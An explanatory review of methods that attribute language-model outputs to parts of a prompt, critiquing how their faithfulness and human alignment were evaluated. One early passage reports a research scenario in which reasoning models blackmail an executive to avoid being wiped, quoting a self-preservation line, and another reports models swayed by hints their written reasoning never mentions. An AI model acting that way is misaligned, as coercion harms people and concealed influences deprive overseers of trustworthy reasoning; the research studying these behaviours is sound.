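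One of the problems, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why. The model first reasons that five digits need four bits each, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because a leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of eventually answering correctly rises sharply. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the rise, because the model has chosen a good plan but hasn't yet done the calculation. The older method keeps the text fixed and doesn't let the model write any more, so it can't measure the effect a sentence has through the text that follows.

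Resampling measures total influence. To isolate direct influence, Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model from attending to one sentence and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where there is less text in between to carry an indirect effect. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given that the measures differ and resampling is noisy. Even so, using one method instead of the other would often change which links appear to matter.

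Ten problems and one main model are too few to show that planning sentences are generally the most important. The method also takes a lot of computation, since sampling 100 continuations per sentence requires over 14,000 for an average chain.

### Sentences that come back

Removing a sentence once may not remove its content, because the model can write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore repeat the resampling until nothing like the sentence reappears, and measure its importance from the resulting continuations.

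Macar and colleagues used this to study a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmail him, and their reasoning can include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

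Sentences about self-preservation mattered very little, although someone reading the reasoning would naturally have picked out the line about survival as the motive. Their content stopped reappearing after about one to four rounds of removal, and removing it changed the outcomes by a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding, since a model could have a motive that doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

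They also found that handwritten replacement sentences meant to discourage blackmail or whistleblowing had effects close to zero. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. An unnatural edit to a prompt can likewise make part of the text look less important than it is.

### Influence that the reasoning never mentions

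Macar and colleagues also studied hints. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model MMLU questions with and without a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. A few of the 40 could have qualified by chance. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

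Comparing answers with and without the hint is leave-one-out applied to one sentence of the prompt. The comparison found an influence that the model's written reasoning omitted, which shows an advantage of perturbing the prompt over reading that reasoning.

To see how the hint worked, they removed it from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and had the model continue 100 times. As they repeated this with more and more of the reasoning, the answer the hint had suggested became steadily more common, usually without a jump at any one sentence. So the reasoning could carry the hint's effect after the hint was gone, and a heat map computed with the reasoning held fixed could miss that effect.

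The gradual rise doesn't prove that the hint biased each step, because any chain of thought that ends in B should make B more likely as the model receives more of it. A good control would use chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Macar and colleagues do report one other sign of bias. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model was given a hint.

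Their résumé study looked for a similar effect of names. They chose eight prompts on which Qwen3-8B's decisions varied and generated 500 chains of thought for each résumé and name. They grouped similar sentences and used a regression to estimate how much of the difference in decisions between Black female and White male names was mediated by the kinds of sentences that appeared. The estimate averaged 77.5% and was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

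This figure may be too high, because the regression doesn't test whether the sentences caused the decisions. Macar and colleagues note that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a refusal 99% of the time but has almost no causal effect, because the earlier text has already determined the answer. A more direct test would repeat the bank's table with names. It would take the reasoning written for one candidate, correct the name and pronouns, and give it to the model with the other candidate's name.

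## Do the highlighted words match those people consider important?

Dehghani and colleagues base their claim that gSMILE's attributions are "human-aligned" on a comparison with keywords. They took ten prompts and some variations, ran 64 altered prompts for each, and marked every word of the original as important (1) or not (0). They then checked whether the words marked important got the highest scores.

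| Model | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Accuracy is the share of words that the heat map marks correctly, either by highlighting a keyword or by leaving any other word unhighlighted. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of highlighted words that are keywords, with recall $R$, the share of keywords that are highlighted: $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$.

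High AUROC values like these are easy to reach on short prompts. In "What is the meaning of life?", the keywords are "meaning" and "life". Pairing each with each of the four unimportant words gives eight comparisons. If an unimportant word outscores a keyword in only one of them, and the keyword scores higher in the rest, the AUROC is 7/8, or about 0.88. The noun-highlighting program described earlier would score 1. Dehghani and colleagues don't report a baseline of this kind for their prompts.

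A high accuracy is even easier to reach. A heat map that highlights nothing is right about four of the six words, an accuracy of 0.67, close to the 0.70 for GPT-3.5. The share of keywords may differ in the other prompts, but the GPT-3.5 figure is not impressive without a baseline.

Llama's F1 can be as low as 0.40 while its AUROC is 0.84 because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas F1 also depends on the cut-off above which a word counts as highlighted. Suppose people consider "life" and "meaning" important, and these words score 0.4 and 0.3 while every other word scores 0.1. The AUROC is 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 highlights nothing, so F1 is 0. Dehghani and colleagues don't give their cut-off, so Llama's low F1 may come from a badly placed cut-off rather than a bad ranking.

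The bigger problem is that Dehghani and colleagues don't say who labeled the keywords. They refer to "human-identified ground truth" when they explain the metric, but they describe no annotators. They also don't say whether anyone chose the keywords before seeing the heat maps. If they chose the keywords themselves, the scores show how well gSMILE's highlighted words match those its designers consider important in some simple prompts. This is a reasonable first check but weak evidence about people in general.

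### Fifty multiple-choice questions

Picov and Goru compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE on 50 questions from the "miscellaneous" category of MMLU and labelled the five most influential words in each. gSMILE ran on gpt-4o-mini itself and RoPE-LIME on its proxy, with 60 altered prompts per question. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations across questions in brackets.

| Method | F1 | AUROC |
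|---|---|---|
| gSMILE | 0.368 (0.216) | 0.431 (0.182) |
| RoPE-LIME | 0.508 (0.191) | 0.563 (0.159) |

RoPE-LIME had a higher average AUROC than gSMILE, and the difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of 50 questions. But both averages are close to 0.5, which is what random scores would get. gSMILE's average is about 2.7 standard errors below 0.5, so it usually scored the labelled words slightly lower than the others.

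The F1 figures are also unimpressive. When a method highlights five words and the label has five, F1 is the share that match, so gSMILE matched about 1.8 words out of five and RoPE-LIME about 2.5. Five words picked at random would match 2.5 on average in a ten-word question and 1.8 in a 14-word question. Picov and Goru don't report question lengths or a random baseline, so we can't tell how much better than guessing either method was.

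### Why did gSMILE do so much worse?

The AUROC was 0.84 or more on one set of prompts and 0.431 on another, which is a large gap. Picov and Goru say that they replicated gSMILE's protocol on MMLU, but the October 2025 version of the gSMILE paper has only heat maps for MMLU, with no scores against labels. The keyword test used different prompts and 64 alterations, while the timing test used 60. So the second result isn't a failed replication of the first, and at least four differences could explain the gap.

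The prompts were probably harder. People can easily agree on the keywords of "What is the meaning of life?", but a trivia question may have several names, dates and qualifiers that all seem important.

The labels also differed. Picov and Goru labelled five words per question, however many mattered, which can lower the score of even a perfectly faithful explanation. Suppose that only two words of an eight-word question affect the answer and that both are among the five labelled. A perfectly faithful explanation ranks these two first and has no basis for ordering the other six. Of the 15 pairs of one labelled and one unlabelled word, it orders the six that contain an influential word correctly and the other nine at random, so its expected AUROC is only $(6+4.5)/15=0.70$.

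The later comparison also included none of the models that Dehghani and colleagues tested, which were GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1. If gpt-4o-mini could often guess a missing word from the rest of the question, its answers would change little when an important word was removed, and the distances between them could mostly reflect differences in wording.

Finally, Picov and Goru were testing a method that competes with their own, and even careful researchers tend to spend more time improving their own method than a competing one. Dehghani and colleagues never give a value for $\sigma$, so Picov and Goru had to choose one, and they don't say which value they used.

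gSMILE's AUROC of 0.431 is below 0.5, which could also be the result of a sign error. gSMILE gives influential words negative coefficients, so ranking words from the highest coefficient to the lowest would put the most influential words last. Correcting this would raise the AUROC to 0.569, level with RoPE-LIME. Picov and Goru describe using the magnitude of the coefficients as the usual practice, so they probably did the same for gSMILE, but their code is worth checking.

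Another possible cause is that deleting a small word such as "of" can garble a question and change the answer a lot. Annotators of a trivia question would instead label "capital" or "1912" as important.

I would not treat either result as a good estimate of how well gSMILE matches human labels, because the gSMILE test was too easy and the MMLU test differed from it in too many ways at once. Running the original gSMILE code on the 50 questions, with the original models, would show whether the prompts and labels were responsible for the different results. Repeating this with gpt-4o-mini would then isolate the effect of the model.

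### Supporting sentences in HotpotQA

Picov and Goru also tested RoPE-LIME on HotpotQA, where the dataset already marks the sentences that support each answer. This is a better source of labels because the developers of the method didn't choose them. They compared Sparse-K, RoPE-LIME's sampling scheme, with leave-one-out. The table gives the average AUROC:

| Sentences in the text | Examples | Sparse-K | Leave-one-out |
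|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.891 | 0.772 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.653 | 0.466 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.641 | 0.447 |
| 9–11 | 99 | 0.622 | 0.498 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.815 | 0.566 |

Sparse-K agreed best with the labels in every group, but its agreement was high only for the shortest and longest texts. On texts of 4 to 11 sentences, it scored a supporting sentence above a non-supporting one less than two-thirds of the time. Leave-one-out was no better than chance on these texts.

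The comparison favours Sparse-K because Picov and Goru tried 18 settings for it and reported the best one for each group, choosing and scoring the settings on the same examples. Leave-one-out had no settings to choose. If 18 equally good settings had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would look about 0.05 better than it was. Because every setting uses the same examples, the real errors are not independent and the bias is probably smaller. It is unlikely to explain all of Sparse-K's lead of 0.12 to 0.19 in the four larger groups, but a fair test would choose the setting on half of the examples and score it on the other half.

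The 0.815 for the longest texts is much less reliable, because it comes from only 24 examples and equivalent settings scored far lower. The winning setting used $K=4\sqrt M$ for a text of $M$ sentences. With this $K$, four of the six formulas for $c$ give the same value, $c=M$, unless the text has more than 256 sentences. The search therefore tested the winning setting four times. The other three versions aren't among the top three results, so they must have ranked below the third-placed setting, which had an AUROC of 0.634. Either a new draw of random masks changed the AUROC by at least 0.18 or there is a mistake in the table. In the other groups, settings that are equivalent in this way have nearly identical scores.

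Picov and Goru say they selected examples with exactly ten documents, yet many of the examples have fewer than ten sentences, so they may have kept only some of the documents. If they kept mainly the relevant ones, the test was easier than finding the evidence among all ten.

### Alignment claims without human judgments

Horovicz and Goldshmidt repeat in their conclusion that TokenSHAP aligns better with human judgments than existing methods do, but they collected no human judgments in either of their experiments, the random-word test and the one on sample size.

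Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, make a similar claim for their method, ConceptX. It works much like TokenSHAP, but scores only content words, such as nouns and verbs, and leaves words like "the" and "of" in place. It can delete a content word or replace it with a neutral word or an antonym, and it compares answers by their embeddings.

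To test alignment, Amara and colleagues had ChatGPT write neutral instructions and added "You are a woman." or "You are a man." to each, making 240 prompts such as "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." They treated the gender word as the correct explanation. ConceptX ranked that word first or second in over 50% of cases on each of three models, compared with less than 10% for TokenSHAP.

However, ConceptX was more likely than TokenSHAP to succeed by chance, because it ranks fewer words. In the CEO prompt, it ranks only "woman", "describe", "CEO" and perhaps "ideal", so random scores would put "woman" in the top two at least half the time. TokenSHAP ranks all eight words, so random scores would put "woman" there only 25% of the time. Both chances are lower in longer instructions, but ConceptX keeps its advantage. A fair comparison would have both methods rank the same words.

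TokenSHAP's result seems to be worse than chance for prompts as short as this one, and gSMILE was also below chance on the MMLU questions. Both methods delete small words as well as important ones and compare the generated texts, so garbled prompts could explain both results. Neither paper tests this explanation.

One version of ConceptX measures how similar each answer is to the word "woman" or "man" instead of to the original answer. It ranked the gender word first nearly twice as often as the standard version. This is expected, because removing "woman" from a prompt is likely to make the answer less similar to "woman". This version is useful for measuring the effect of gender when someone already suspects it matters, but in this test the comparison word steers it strongly toward the word it is supposed to rank first.

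The test also assumes that the models' answers depended on gender. ConceptX gave the gender words lower scores on GPT-4o mini than on the other two models, and Amara and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4o mini was less biased. They may be right, but low scores could also mean that the method failed, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Comparing the model's answers with "man" and "woman" swapped, as in the résumé study, would show which explanation is correct.

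In this test, Amara and colleagues took the word labels for film reviews and harmful requests from GPT-4o mini rather than from people. Matching these labels therefore shows agreement with GPT-4o mini, not necessarily with people. Some of the labels are odd. For "remains utterly satisfied to remain the same throughout", which the dataset classes as negative, the label is "utterly".

Scoring only content words also has a drawback. In a separate test, Amara and colleagues deleted the top-ranked word of each film review and measured how much a sentiment classifier's prediction changed. When the model being explained was Gemma-3-4B, the average change was 0.33 with TokenSHAP's choice of word and at most 0.30 with ConceptX's. They attribute the difference to words like "not" and "without", which carry much of the sentiment but which ConceptX leaves out.

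### How far do people agree with each other?

We can't expect a method to match human labels better than people match each other's. For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues reported agreement between annotators of 0.62 to 0.85, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The details make these figures less reassuring, although they look fairly good.

The highest value, for the fact-checking dataset FEVER, comes from only 24 documents. For three datasets, members of the research team labelled a sample and compared their labels with the existing ones. For three others, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote, which included that annotator's own vote.

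Including an annotator's own vote in the majority can raise kappa a lot. Suppose three people each mark every word by tossing a coin. Any two of them agree on a word half the time, so their kappa is 0. But each agrees with the majority 75% of the time, because an annotator is outvoted only when both others disagree with them. Chance agreement with the majority is 50%, so kappa is $(0.75-0.50)/(1-0.50)=0.50$. The yes/no questions in ERASER had three annotators and a kappa of 0.62 measured this way, so the agreement between any two annotators was probably much lower.

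The labels may also be incomplete. DeYoung and colleagues note that the marked passages are generally enough to justify the answer but may not include all the evidence. If a film review calls the plot "dull" and the acting "wooden", and the annotator marks only "dull", a method that highlights "wooden" loses points even if the model relied on that word. To reduce this problem, DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller labels for some of the test examples.

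Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, studied how much the labels depend on the annotators and their instructions. Three workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site labeled each of 100 film review sentences and 100 common-sense questions. When the study admitted anyone with an approval rating above 80%, workers marked no words in about 17% of their responses to the common-sense questions, although the instructions warned that such responses would be rejected. In other responses, they marked only the first word or chose words apparently at random. Requiring higher ratings helped but did not solve the problem, so Chiang and Lee selected good workers by hand for the rest of the study.

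Even the good workers marked very different amounts of text under different instructions. They marked 21% of the words in a film review when asked to mark words whose removal would make them less confident of the sentiment, and 45% when shown examples with long highlighted phrases. Workers agreed with each other most under the instruction about removing words, and showing them examples did not improve agreement.

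The instructions affected how well explanation methods seemed to work. Chiang and Lee compared several methods with the labels for film reviews, using BERT, an older and much smaller language model, as the classifier. The table gives kappa for three of the seven instructions:

| Method | Mark words that support the sentiment | Mark words whose removal would matter | Examples with long phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
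| Gradient | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradient | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Integrated gradient, which averages the gradient as the input goes from blank to the real text, is the best method when annotators get one set of instructions and clearly worse than the plain gradient when they get another. If a paper reports that one method slightly outperforms another, the difference could therefore be due to how the instructions were worded.

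LIME, the method here most similar to gSMILE, had a kappa of 0.27 to 0.33 across all seven instructions. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Chiang and Lee compared each explanation with all three annotators and kept the best match. The classifier was 91% accurate, so LIME's low agreement was not simply due to a bad classifier. The result comes from only one dataset and one small model, but until there is evidence otherwise, I would expect a LIME-style method to agree with human labels at about this level.

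Leave-one-out is a useful check on what the labels mean because it measures how removing each word affects the model, and people were told to imagine the same removal when labeling. The agreement between the two is still only 0.34, so the words whose removal people think would matter are often different from the words whose removal affects BERT.

Researchers who use existing datasets often can't find out how the labels were made. Chiang and Lee reviewed the seven datasets in ERASER and found details about the workers for some and detailed instructions for others, but no dataset had both.

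### Language models and human labels

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, measured agreement with human labels and faithfulness in the same study. They used three datasets that other researchers had labelled:

- e-SNLI has pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or neither.
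- FEVER has factual claims, and the model decides whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes each one.
- MedicalBios has short biographies, and the model guesses the person's medical occupation.

One pair in e-SNLI consists of the sentences "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing". Human annotators marked "Five" and "ten", the two words that contradict each other. When prompted for the important words, GPT-4 Turbo returned "children" and "ten", and Llama 3 8B returned "children" and "playing".

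Fayyaz and colleagues compared answers like these with gradient-based scores, taking from each method as many words as the annotators had marked. They also fine-tuned the smaller models, training them further on the task. The table gives F1 for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo. The gradient method shown multiplies each word's gradient by its embedding.

| How the words were chosen | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
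|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Gradient, Llama 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Gradient, Llama 3 after fine-tuning | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Asking Llama 3 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Asking Llama 3 after fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Asking GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

Most of the results for e-SNLI and MedicalBios are well above chance. On FEVER, the gradient scores for Llama 3 barely beat random words, and Llama's own choices were worse than random. ERASER measured an F1 of 0.80 for human annotators on e-SNLI, although it compared each annotator with a majority that included them. The best gradient result in the table is a bit less than halfway from random words to the human score.

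The study did not include LIME or any other surrogate, so it can't show where gSMILE or MExGen would rank. It has a random baseline, independent labels and several hundred test examples, all of which the gSMILE evaluation lacks. The models tested are now old, and GPT-4 Turbo's lead suggests that newer models, when asked to pick the important words, might choose more like people do.

Words that better match people's choices also don't necessarily explain the model more faithfully. After fine-tuning, Llama 3's own choices on MedicalBios matched the human labels much better than the gradient scores did (0.60 against 0.47). But masking the words that the model named changed its answer 16% of the time, compared with 19% for the words chosen by gradient. That difference is only about three biographies, too few to show that the gradient scores were more faithful.

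### When the model is at fault

Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B was right on only 38% of the e-SNLI examples, compared with about 33% for guessing. It answered that the second sentence followed from the first more than 80% of the time. Masking every word of the input never changed its answer.

A faithful explanation of those answers would give every word a score near zero, because none of the words affected them. It could not match the human labels, which show why the *correct* answer is correct. Someone who looked only at the agreement score would blame the explanation method, when the problem was that the model's answers did not depend on the sentences.

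Fine-tuning provides a way to test this interpretation, because it changes the model and leaves the explanation method and the labels as they were. F1 for Llama 2's gradient scores rose from 0.35 to 0.46 on e-SNLI. On FEVER, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its agreement with the labels over the course of fine-tuning was 0.70 to 0.97, depending on the model. (Here the gradient scores explained the correct label even when the model had chosen another one, which may account for some of the low agreement at the start.)

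So an agreement score depends partly on the model being explained. Claude 2.1 had the highest AUROC with gSMILE. It may have relied more on the keywords than the other models did, or gSMILE may have explained it better. The keyword test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Human labels become a better guide to which words affect a model's answer once the model has learned the task. Fayyaz and colleagues masked the words that people had marked and compared the effect with masking the same number of words chosen by each explanation method. For the fine-tuned models, masking the human-marked words changed the answer more often than masking any method's choices in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. On e-SNLI, for example, it changed Llama 3's answer 51% of the time, compared with 46% for the best method and 28% for random words. If a method disagrees with people about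 a model that performs well, it is therefore reasonable to suspect the method first.

The same experiment can settle individual disagreements, as in the bank's case, by removing the annotator's words from one copy of the prompt and the highlighted words from another, then comparing how much the answer changes. If neither removal changes the answer, the model may have the same information from elsewhere in the prompt, or it may not need it.

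That last case could affect the HotpotQA results. The questions are about facts from Wikipedia, which language models have usually seen in training. A model that remembers the answer can give it without the documents, so deleting a supporting sentence has little effect, and a faithful method gives that sentence a low score. Picov and Goru don't report checking for this. Asking each question without the documents would identify many of these cases, and the evaluator could report them separately.

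## Do people find these explanations convincing, and do they help?

Even if a heat map matches human labels, people may not find it convincing, and it may not help them predict the model's behavior or catch its mistakes. The human evaluations of MExGen and FeatureSHAP only asked people for their opinions, which is much easier than measuring whether the explanations helped them.

### The MExGen survey

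Monteiro Paes and colleagues recruited 96 people at a large technology company who described themselves as machine learning practitioners and used language models. They excluded eight who failed the eligibility checks or gave invalid responses, which left 88.

Each participant read news articles drawn at random from a set of ten, along with DistilBART's summaries of them. They then compared pairs of heat maps of the same article, in which darker blue meant a higher score. There were seven pairs:

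- Two pairs compared BERTScore with log probability as the scalarizer, once using C-LIME and once using L-SHAP.
- Three pairs compared C-LIME, L-SHAP and PartitionSHAP with each other.
- Two pairs compared scores for whole sentences with a mixture of sentence and phrase scores.

For the first five pairs, participants chose the heat map that better explained how the model had generated the summary, and then the one they preferred. They could also answer that the two were identical. The table gives the results for the scalarizers.

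| Question | Method | BERTScore | Log probability | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which explains the summary better? | C-LIME | 54.5% | 35.2% | 10.2% |
| Which explains the summary better? | L-SHAP | 60.2% | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Which do you prefer? | C-LIME | 62.5% | 29.5% | 8.0% |
| Which do you prefer? | L-SHAP | 64.8% | 31.8% | 3.4% |

Across the two methods combined, 57% of answers favoured BERTScore as the better explanation (95% confidence interval 50% to 65%), and 64% preferred it (56% to 71%). Monteiro Paes and colleagues report both results as significantly above chance, but the first is borderline.

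The widths of the intervals suggest that the analysis treated all 176 answers as independent, although each participant gave two answers about the same article. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is. But "identical" answers are counted in the percentages as votes against BERTScore. Of the answers that picked one of the two heat maps, about 62% favoured BERTScore as the better explanation, so the direction of the result is probably right, at least for these ten articles.

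### People and deletion tests disagree

The deletion tests did not predict this result. In those tests, explanations of DistilBART's news summaries built with log probability did well on every measure used.

One possible reason is that participants had only the article, the summary and the shading. They couldn't delete a sentence and see what DistilBART wrote without it, so the natural way to judge a heat map was to check whether the dark text resembled the summary. BERTScore compares the meanings of texts, so its heat maps may highlight such text more often. This is a guess that the survey did not test. Participants also rated whether the shading was too spread out or too concentrated on a seven-point scale. The averages were similar (4.66 for BERTScore and 4.32 for log probability), so concentration probably isn't the reason.

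For the three attribution methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of pairwise comparisons into a single ranking. It gives each method $i$ an ability $a_i$ and assumes that people choose method $i$ over method $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{a_i}}{e^{a_i}+e^{a_j}}.$$

C-LIME had the highest ability and L-SHAP the lowest for both perceived faithfulness and preference. The table compares the p-values with each method's area under the deletion curve for DistilBART on XSUM, the dataset that supplied the ten articles.

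| Comparison | Areas under the deletion curve | p, perceived faithfulness | p, preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME and L-SHAP | 13.6 and 13.8 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| PartitionSHAP and L-SHAP | 9.4 and 13.8 | 0.046 | 0.176 |
| C-LIME and PartitionSHAP | 13.6 and 9.4 | 0.569 | 0.176 |

With three comparisons, the threshold for significance is a p-value of about 0.017, so only the difference between C-LIME and L-SHAP is significant. These two methods were almost equal in the deletion test. PartitionSHAP did much worse than both in that test, but participants didn't clearly prefer C-LIME to PartitionSHAP, and they ranked PartitionSHAP slightly but not significantly above L-SHAP.

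Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the survey results match their automated evaluation. The figures for PartitionSHAP suggest the opposite, although a larger survey might have found that people prefer C-LIME to PartitionSHAP.

They also state the main limitation: the survey measures how well people *think* a method explains the model, which may differ from how well it does. They believe the participants' experience with language models improved their judgments. It may have helped, but even an expert can't see from a heat map which deletions would change the summary.

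They suggest that having access only to a model's text may sometimes be no disadvantage, since people favoured BERTScore. That would follow if the aim were to satisfy the reader, but the deletion tests are better evidence of what influenced the model, and log probability does better on those tests.

On the last two pairs, 56% of answers favoured the mixture of sentences and phrases and 44% favoured whole sentences, but the difference was not significant. Scoring whole sentences takes fewer calls to the model, so it is a reasonable default for a summary unless the user needs the exact phrase.

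### FeatureSHAP: scoring the requirements of a programming prompt

Programmers may find even phrases too small a unit. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureSHAP, which uses Shapley values to score larger parts of a prompt. When the prompt asks for code, a language model splits the prompt into parts such as the task description and each requirement. When the prompt contains code to summarise, a parser splits the code into blocks.

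FeatureSHAP is much faster than TokenSHAP because it divides the prompt into fewer parts. For a prompt asking for code, FeatureSHAP tried seven combinations of parts on average, while TokenSHAP needed about 142 altered prompts. With GPT-4.1-nano, FeatureSHAP took about 15 seconds on average and TokenSHAP took about 51.

The scores depend on how the language model splits the prompt, and the split can vary between runs. When Vitale and colleagues had the model split each prompt ten times, the most common split appeared in 86% of runs on average, but in only 20% of runs for the least stable prompt.

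To check the scores, they inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras navigating caves, and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. FeatureSHAP gave the inserted sentence an average score of 0.01 to 0.05, depending on the model and task. The averages were 0.04 to 0.10 for TokenSHAP and 0.16 to 0.19 for random scores.

This test improves on TokenSHAP's own random-word test, which did not check that the inserted words were irrelevant. But it is easy to pass. It only uses cases where the inserted sentence leaves the output unchanged, so if the model's answers are deterministic, leave-one-out would always give that sentence a score of exactly zero. The test shows that FeatureSHAP mostly ignores irrelevant text, but not that it ranks the real requirements correctly.

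Vitale and colleagues recruited 37 people from their academic network for the human evaluation. They describe the participants as practitioners, but 26 were doctoral or master's students and only seven worked in industry. Each participant rated the same six FeatureSHAP explanations of GPT-4.1-nano's outputs, three for writing code and three for summarising it. The examples came from the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of prompt length, which is a better selection method than choosing explanations that look good.

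Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the darkest parts were the most important to the output (faithfulness). They also rated whether the shading helped them understand the output, check it against the input and decide whether to accept it (usefulness). The median was 4 for both measures on both tasks. The second code-writing example had the lowest median faithfulness rating, 3.

We can't tell how good a rating of 4 is, because no participant rated, for comparison, a heat map with random shading, a TokenSHAP explanation or an output with no explanation. People who see a neat display of sensible requirements might give it a 4 whatever the shading, particularly if they know the researchers.

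The faithfulness question also measures how well an explanation matches the participant's own view of what matters. One participant praised an explanation because the highest-scoring parts were "precisely the important ones".

Participants' comments suggest that the explanations could help or mislead. One participant said that seeing the model neglect the part about regular expressions would lead them to write a better prompt. Another worried that they might "mistakenly accept generated code" that handled the highlighted requirements well but left out the others. The survey didn't record any decisions that could be judged right or wrong, so it can't show which outcome is more common. Vitale and colleagues' claim that FeatureSHAP helps people make more informed decisions therefore rests on participants' opinions.

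### Do explanations help people predict the model?

In their prediction tests, Hase and Bansal compared how accurately people guessed a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

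Their forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the inputs from phase 2 again.

Hase and Bansal tested participants on different inputs from the ones explained, because an explanation can give away the output it explains. They also balanced the inputs the model got right and those it got wrong, so that participants couldn't do well just by knowing the task.

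Across the forward and counterfactual tests combined, participants correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for film reviews before seeing explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +11. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points from a baseline of 71% ($p=0.014$). None of the other four explanation methods had a significant effect on the combined results for either kind of data.

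The result for reviews is disappointing, but its interval is wide enough to include a useful gain. The result for income is less certain than it looks because it is the best of ten comparisons, and some of the gain could come from studying the examples twice.

LIME may well have done better on the income data because the same few variables describe every person. Someone who learns that the model relies on education can apply this to the next person, but a high score for "dull" in one film review doesn't help with a review that doesn't contain the word. If this is the reason, heat maps of prompts may not help much either, because prompts vary even more than film reviews do.

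Participants gave some of their highest ratings to an explanation that combined several methods, but it did not clearly improve their predictions of the model's output on either kind of data. The high ratings in the MExGen and FeatureSHAP surveys are therefore weak evidence that those explanations help people predict a model's output.

These were small classifiers. No prediction test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given people perturbation scores for a generative language model's prompt, though one may exist. Poché and colleagues describe work from 2025 that extended counterfactual prediction to generated text and found that explanations helped more with tasks that require a skill than with tasks that require knowledge. They also note that researchers increasingly replace human participants with language models because human studies are hard to scale, but their results suggest that the models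 are poor substitutes.

### Highlights can make wrong answers more convincing

A user who only wants to know whether to trust an answer may not need to predict the model's behavior. The closest test of highlighting for this purpose is in *HoT* (2025), which introduces Highlighted Chain of Thought, a prompting method in which the model repeats the question, marks the key facts in it and marks where its answer uses them. The model chooses these highlights itself, so they aren't perturbation scores, but they look similar to the user.

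In the user study, 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with up to two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see answers with highlights or the same answers without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 s | 62 s |
| Correct answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
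| Wrong answers that students accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |

The highlights saved time but made students accept many more wrong answers. If the published standard deviations describe the variation between students, and the two groups were about the same size, the increase in accepted wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors. The increase in accepted correct answers is about 0.9 standard errors, so the evidence that the highlights did harm is stronger than the evidence that they improved judgment.

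According to *HoT*, highlights should still improve accuracy on real datasets, where most answers are correct. The figures in the table support this if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, students would judge about 82% of answers correctly with highlights and 78% without. But someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be right 90% of the time. People check answers to catch the wrong ones, and the highlights made students worse at that.

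Other kinds of explanation have similar effects. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people and found that supporting details made participants rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or the supporting details were inconsistent.

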